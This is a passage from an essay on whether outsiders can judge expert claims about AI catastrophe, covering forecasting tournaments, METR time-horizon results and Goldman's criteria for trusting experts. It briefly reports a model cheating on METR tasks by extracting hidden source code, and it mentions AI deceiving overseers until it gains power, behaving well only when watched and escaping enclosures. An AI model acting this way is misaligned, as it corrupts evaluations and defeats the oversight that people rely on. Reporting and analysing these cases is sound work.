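Alice notices that people who choose to work on a danger were probably worried about it already. Suppose that 30% of 10,000 researchers in the wider field are worried, and that one in ten of the worried researchers moves into safety work, compared with one in 200 of the rest. The safety field will then contain 300 worried people and 35 others, so about 90% of its members will be worried, even though nobody changed their mind by studying the question. A commenter added that expertise does not keep increasing all the way to the centre of the field, since someone with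 no qualifications in the field founded MoreRight and trained most of its members.

Another commenter suggested a better defence for Bob. He may not understand why machine-learning systems are hard to steer, but he can see that they sometimes misbehave and are becoming more powerful, and he can follow the argument that this will become a serious problem if both continue. Bob would then be checking the parts he can and relying on others for the rest. This demands more of him than finding the people on a forum clever, though he wouldn't be claiming to have judged the whole case.

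### A trained reader who could not decide

Careful study does not always produce an opinion. A data scientist in Finland described how she tried to form a view on AI danger and failed. She had a master's degree, several years of paid work in machine learning, and friends in the effective altruism movement, many of whom considered AI a major threat. She read the two best-known books on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took a course on AI safety. Bostrom's book made her take the danger less seriously, partly because of a passage about aliens in other universes. But when she looked for people who had worked in machine learning before they came to AI safety, all three who answered said it had deeply influenced them.

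She did learn to judge some of the pieces. Her university's most popular online course taught that a superintelligent system would be clever enough to realise that people who ask for paper clips don't want the whole Earth turned into a paper clip factory. After her reading, she could explain the mistake. A system may understand what people want without having any reason to do it. An outsider could find this error even though it came from a university course on AI.

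Much of what stopped her had little to do with evidence. She was afraid of what it would mean if almost everyone in the movement was wrong, or if nearly everyone who had taught her was. In discussions she found herself acting as if she already agreed. She also noticed that other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, seemed likely to her only when she knew nothing about the field, and she wondered whether other people's worries worked the same way. Someone who admitted having no interest in machine learning had begun to take the risk less seriously because the data scientist knew about AI and did not seem to think the danger important.

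## The case that nobody is yet an expert on AI danger

Some people argue that nobody can yet judge AI danger well. They say that a person may know how to build a model without knowing what it will do to the world, and that no field has a record of predicting such effects. People who defer to machine-learning specialists and people who trust careful outsiders both assume that somebody can already judge the danger well.

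### When experience makes judgement reliable

Daniel Kahneman is known for experiments on how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders, whose intuitions are often excellent. They spent several years working out when an expert's intuition deserves trust, and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

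Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because such infections have early signs and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Stock pickers cannot meet the conditions, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

A machine-learning engineer tuning a model is in much the same position as the nurse. The engineer might change the mix of training text, train a small version of the model and see within hours whether it makes fewer errors. Similar changes tend to have similar effects, and an engineer may run hundreds of these trials in a year. An experienced engineer's hunch that a training run is about to fail therefore deserves considerable trust.

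Neither condition holds when the same engineer estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases to learn from, and nobody will ever be able to tell the engineer whether the estimate was right. Years of releasing models without a catastrophe may not be useful feedback, because the danger might begin only at a level of ability those models haven't reached. In that case, those years would look the same whether or not the danger was real.

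A professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Professionals often don't know where their skill ends, so an engineer may be as confident about whether AI will cause extinction as about a training run.

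Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, because in one large study experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. If the long-term effects of AI are similarly hard to forecast, reading widely will not help careful outsiders much either.

Their conditions apply to intuition, though, not to all reasoning. No track record supports trusting an engineer who says only that the risk "feels like 10%", but other people can check an engineer's argument, such as the one for instrumental convergence.

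### Predictions of human-level AI

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since 1950, so there is some evidence about how reliable such forecasts are. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, expected them to be poor, because the event is unique and forecasters get almost no feedback. They also distinguished progress that needs only hard work from progress that needs new insights. Managers can estimate how long a large but familiar project will take, while mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

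Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. They judged that 62 of the dated predictions came from experts and 33 from non-experts, and compared the two groups. The dates were often decades apart. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise added anything.

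The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not identify who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a prediction. A prediction marked "expert authority" could come from an expert who gave no reasons or from a journalist who quoted one. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error.

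Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's background, in an analysis that appeared in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
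|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. A difference between groups also does not show which was more accurate. AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they already expected quick success. The database also leaned towards people who had made public predictions. In one 1970s survey, most of the computer scientists apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

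The study shows that people who have thought about when human-level AI will arrive disagree by decades, which is hard to explain if many of them have real skill at predicting it. It leaves open whether experts predict AI better than other people do. It also covers only the timing of human-level AI, which is probably easier to predict than whether it will be dangerous.

### A subject without a field

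Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said that there are no experts on the subject. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he estimated a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2060, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The estimate drew on several technical reports, many of them by Open Philanthropy. Outside specialists had reviewed most of these, but machine-learning researchers reviewed only one report, neuroscientists only another and economists only a third.

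Karnofsky particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture but are in a different business. He also doubted that such forecasting suits a university department. Predicting election winners, for example, differs from political science, which tries to explain how governments and voters interact. Several groups now measure AI progress full time, but measuring what AI systems can do doesn't give these groups a track record of predicting what those systems will do to humanity.

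### Probabilities without a basis

If there are no experts, it is unclear what a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not rely on such figures. In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine the ways a forecaster could justify one to a sceptic.

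One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these give no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems that worry people.

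Another way is to calculate the risk from a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such a system.

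Without either basis, a forecaster can only point to a record of good predictions on other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record can show skill at judging very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 1% floor matters for only about one event in a hundred. Even then it costs the forecaster only about 0.01 points on a common scoring rule. The average loss per event is therefore about 0.01², or 0.0001 points. Luck affects the scores far more than that, and because its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, the number needed to tell the two forecasters apart is about

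1 / 0.01⁴ = 100 million.

That figure assumes the two forecasters predict different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. But hardly anyone makes that many forecasts in a lifetime, so a good record on elections is still little help in deciding whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in a million.

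Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that it cannot give one if the restriction rests on a guess. They don't object to forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

### The reply that everyone is estimating anyway

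*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by someone who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers only make those claims clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is itself a forecast, and the paper asks how large the increase would be.

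Writing the numbers down also exposes mistakes. In the essay's own example, a person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers cannot all be right, because the chance of extinction today must be at least

1% × 0.1% = 1 in 100,000.

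The person's first estimate is at least ten times too low to be consistent with the other two. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so checking them for consistency does not answer the complaint that they have no basis.

A decision can also imply a probability that nobody has stated. Suppose that a law would cost society one unit of welfare and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The law is worth passing if

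½ × p × 1,000 > 1,

which means that p, the chance of catastrophe without the law, is above 0.2%. A government that weighed these costs and benefits and rejected the law would be acting as if p were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may also reject the law because it cannot justify the law to the people it would restrict. That is a reasonable principle, but it is a view about who bears the burden of proof, and it does not follow from anyone's ignorance about AI.

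### Precaution or disregard

People who agree that there are no experts recommend opposite policies. Karnofsky thinks that the lack of experts is itself frightening and that people should act before a mature field exists. He argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for climate science to develop before trying to reduce them. He accepts some risk of self-delusion in order to act in time.

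The case for precaution needs a reason to single out AI. Nobody is an expert on alien invasions either, and governments sensibly do not prepare for them. Anyone who favours precaution has to argue that an AI catastrophe is more plausible than many other imaginable disasters, which is already a rough judgement of probability. The proposed measures must also reduce the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions would. They write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that rivals can match the leading systems within months, so limits on access would gain little time unless governments made them ever more intrusive.

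*Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends the opposite: setting the danger aside, dismissing long-range forecasts that people hold with low confidence, and attending to harms that are already visible. But low confidence in an estimate of 10% doesn't show that the risk is zero. To disregard the danger, a person also has to assume that the true risk is small, or that clear warning signs will appear while there is still time to act.

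Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and was glad that people research them. But the 2024 essay opposed restrictions on AI development and said they would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.

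Their confidence comes from separate beliefs, which they set out in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be a "normal technology" like electricity, transformative but under human control and slow to spread. Companies and institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and should not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. A system that ignored traffic laws to fetch paper clips faster would never earn that trust. A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

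These are predictions about AI and could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, and forecasting tournaments can test that prediction.

Some measures make sense under either policy. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to act later, on the assumption that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic biology and stronger computer defences for hospitals and power grids. Someone with no idea how likely extinction is can support those measures, because they also protect against human attackers. But they might not stop a superintelligence.

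## Does technical knowledge make forecasts about AI more accurate?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but people also make forecasts that can be checked within a few years, such as when an AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If training in machine learning helps people predict AI, specialists should make these forecasts more accurately than outsiders.

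### What specialists know about the danger claim

Machine-learning specialists have not necessarily studied the case that AI is dangerous. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The 111 who answered rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety research, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

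Only 2% of respondents were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more. The paper's abstract overstates this gap by saying that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the paper's own table, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew something about it.

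People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. One term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion.

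Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Opinions could also affect what people read, since those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. But the reading took less than five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of months of study.

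The safety researchers in the survey were the most worried group, but there were very few of them. The published percentages fit a group of about eight, and the average answers appear to come from seven. Most had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average of 1.57, while academics gave it 3.27. One person could not account for that gap of 1.70, since changing one of seven answers from 1 to 5 would raise the average by only about 0.57. Still, seven people drawn mostly from one programme cannot represent safety researchers as a whole.

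The survey's most reassuring and alarming figures are also easy to overinterpret. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those percentages add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and that it still deserves attention.

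AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of thousands of NeurIPS authors. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. These surveys give a better picture of what researchers believe than 111 answers do, although the responses shift with the definition of human-level AI. But no survey of opinions, however large, can show whether those opinions are accurate, because testing accuracy requires questions with known answers.

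### Experts and superforecasters compared

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on geopolitics. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the experts came from "various domains relevant to existential risk". An AI expert in the tournament was therefore not necessarily someone who trains models, so the results are only an indirect test of whether machine-learning knowledge makes forecasts more accurate.

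By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The experts did better on AI. Four of the questions were about tests on which AI systems later did better than most participants expected. Three of the tests were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

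| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column holds likelihood ratios, which say how many times more probable an outcome was on one view than on the other. Suppose a reader had trusted the two groups equally about AI. After the Olympiad result, that reader should consider the experts' view 3.7 times as credible as the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply:

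2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The four outcomes were not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who had learned in 2023 that models were far ahead of expectations on MATH would have raised their forecast for the Olympiad too. Independence would also mean that the experts gave the four results together a chance of about 0.2%, which few of them would have accepted. At the opposite extreme, if an AI winning gold by 2025 guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, and the combined ratio would be 3.7. A ratio of 65 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, but the true ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, and I think it is nearer 3.7.

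Even a modest ratio favours the experts on AI, but the climate questions suggest this may be because people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress in it, and the AI experts happened to work on one that was progressing fast. On the climate questions, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters, but they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI experts were also too cautious about AI, since they gave the Olympiad result a chance of less than one in eleven.

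An educated sample of the public did far worse than the experts or the superforecasters. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So something about the participants helped, whether knowledge, practice or the months they spent on the questions. But superforecasters matched the experts overall without special training in most of these subjects.

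Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules that need no expertise: predict that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The questions happened to favor these rules somewhat, since many asked about rare events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. An outsider who wants to predict a measured quantity over the next few years would do well to start by extending its current trend.

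### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In June 2025 the same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The experts include computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, so researchers can compare the forecasts of people who know machine learning with those of other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that forecasts differed little between these groups of experts, including between computer scientists and economists, and that the differences were seldom statistically significant.

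One early question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The panel's report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), gives the answers of 277 experts who responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027. The figures for 2030 and 2040 were 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

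The experts disagreed widely around these medians. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. Many of the optimists cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics argued that Olympiad questions can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such creative mathematics at all.

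On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Alpöge works at Anthropic and developed the proof with its Claude model in about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The groups behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

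Mathematical expertise had not helped people foresee this either. A month earlier, Terence Tao, widely considered the world's finest mathematician, had suggested that humans and AI might solve the problem by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime.

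For the panel's question to resolve as "yes" by the end of 2027, Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial if a majority of five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field agree that the AI's part is original and important, and that people could probably not have produced it without the AI.

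The Clay Mathematics Institute requires that at least two years pass after a solution appears in a suitable publication, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute's president has called the proof an announcement of historic significance, but the institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Two years from November 2026 is November 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no" if the organisers wait for formal recognition. It might resolve as "yes" if they accept an earlier statement.

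Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that it led him to put the chance at 2% for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He based the 2% on the Clay Institute's procedures rather than on doubts about AI, and he expected faster AI progress than the median expert did. His forecasts for 2030 and 2040 reflect his expectations of AI more, but they also depend on the Clay Institute's pace, which took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.

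The proof surprised most of the panel, but it does not show whose knowledge was more useful. If two groups give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the event does not favor either group.

### Forecasts of how long a task AI can finish

A more regular test comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR finds out how long each task takes a human expert, then has the AI attempt the same tasks, most of which involve software. It fits a curve to the results that gives the AI's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

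The two horizons can be far apart. Suppose that an AI has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and that its odds of success halve each time the task becomes twice as long. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the AI reaches it on tasks a quarter as long:

12 hours / 4 = 3 hours.

A headline about a 12-hour AI would not contradict a forecast of three hours if the forecast concerned the 80% horizon.

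The panel's 2026 forecasts were all for the 80% horizon. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and when it opened, the longest on record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

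Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months over the roughly eight months that remained in the year. The groups also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. If the Mythos figure doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in a little under ten months, in early 2027, which is sooner than any of the three groups expected.

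METR's later results for the 50% horizon are not a direct test of these forecasts, and they have become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range from 5 to 40, if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Technical knowledge does matter here, because an outsider who saw only one of those figures could misjudge the model's horizon by a factor of more than 20. METR also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

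The panel's coding forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The section had only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

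People who work close to the technology can still underestimate its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) is by a forecaster who published predictions for the year on 14 January and later joined METR. By February, the forecaster already thought the software engineering predictions were much too conservative.

Specialists underestimated AI's progress on both the Olympiad and programming, and superforecasters guessed even lower on the Olympiad. By May, AI had nearly reached the time horizon that both groups expected for December. Several low forecasts are harder to put down to bad luck than one would be, so an outsider can reasonably adjust upwards a typical forecast of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. The same adjustment may not suit forecasts about how society will use AI, such as the share of taxi rides in driverless cars, because most of those can't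 be checked yet.

Forecasters have begun to raise their own expectations of AI. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, members of the panel twice rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89, and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters still expect slightly less from AI than the experts do, but the gap between them has narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17.

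### From accurate forecasts to the danger claim

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the danger. The tournament therefore doesn't support the idea that outsiders should adopt the most accurate forecasters' view of extinction. With so few questions, the comparison could have missed a weak connection, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

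Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, above all about AI. Participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's mind. But superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on one question in a panel survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public.

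The same survey allows a rough estimate of how much the speed of AI progress matters to the danger. It asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how capable AI became by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
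| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, a person who went from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would multiply their estimate of the risk for this century by five. The record of forecasts that proved too low is a reason to move in that direction. But Hinton's and LeCun's estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of a thousand or more, so most of the gap must come from other disagreements, such as whether highly capable systems would pursue harmful goals and whether people could stop them. The forecasts scored so far were about test results and other measures of progress, and a person could have got all of them right while being badly wrong about those questions.

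The panel's newer questions will not fill the gap soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's survey of June and July 2026. That survey turned to the benefits of AI, with questions on topics such as American life expectancy in 2100, a forecast that cannot be scored for more than 70 years.

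## Can an outsider tell which expert to believe?

A good record of forecasting AI progress does not show who is right about the danger, so an outsider needs another way to choose which expert to rely on. Hardwig thought that laypeople have no method for choosing when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepts that novices seldom share an expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argues that they can still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, ratings by qualified people (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

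Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a hard test for this list because they have similar training, but LeCun reaches the opposite conclusion from the other two.

### Goldman's evidence applied to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot find out whether they are true. A novice can still see how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Quick and fluent delivery is a much weaker sign, because people can learn it without learning the subject.

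Each side in the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in can keep answering the other. LeCun blames leaky enclosures. A worried specialist can reply that more capable agents will escape better enclosures, and LeCun can reply that engineers will keep improving them. An outsider may learn more by checking whether LeCun has answered one specific worry, such as that a system might behave well only while people are watching.

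Credentials don't help an outsider choose among the three either. They shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Hinton won his Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks too. According to Goldman, a credential shows that established authorities think someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. There are no agreed methods for judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so no authority can certify that anyone has mastered them.

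An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising, but the gap is large enough to make a reader cautious.

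Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. LeCun worked for Meta for years and then started his own AI company, so he would lose money if governments restricted AI development. Bengio founded a non-profit that works on safer AI, which attracts more support if people take the danger seriously. This comparison slightly favours Hinton, but it does not show that LeCun is wrong, since he might hold the same opinion without the company. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased, and suspects that this is usually the case.

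Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can check that today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date will be able to see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. But nobody could check a prediction of human extinction after it came true, and accuracy on shorter-term questions about AI has not correlated with any particular view of the danger.

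### Why counting heads fails

That leaves the number of experts on each side, which Goldman shows with probability theory can be very weak evidence. This applies both to Hinton and Bengio outnumbering LeCun two to one and to the thousands of opinions in surveys of AI researchers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist would accept the danger claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The specialist's belief is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds. If ten such specialists reached the belief independently, together they would multiply the odds by

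2¹⁰ = 1,024.

But if nine of them had simply copied the tenth, the ten together would only double the odds, just as one does. Goldman's general rule covers the cases in between. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. Once a novice has taken X's belief into account, Y's belief multiplies the odds by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

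If Y always copies X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same when X is right as when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts only if Y would sometimes have noticed that X was mistaken. For example, Y might have done a separate experiment or tested X's reasons against objections that X had never considered.

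Bengio and Hinton have known each other's work for decades and have read many of the same arguments about AI, so their views are not fully independent. But LeCun belongs to the same circle and rejects their conclusion, which suggests that its members do not simply copy one another. Bengio's agreement is probably some evidence for Hinton's view, though weaker than agreement from an expert with no ties to Hinton, and an outsider cannot quantify its strength.

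The same problem affects the large surveys of AI researchers. If most respondents took their opinions from a few famous colleagues or from the news, thousands of answers might contain only a few dozen independent judgements. Most people in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so many had probably never worked through the argument themselves. This weakens the evidence from sceptical and worried researchers equally.

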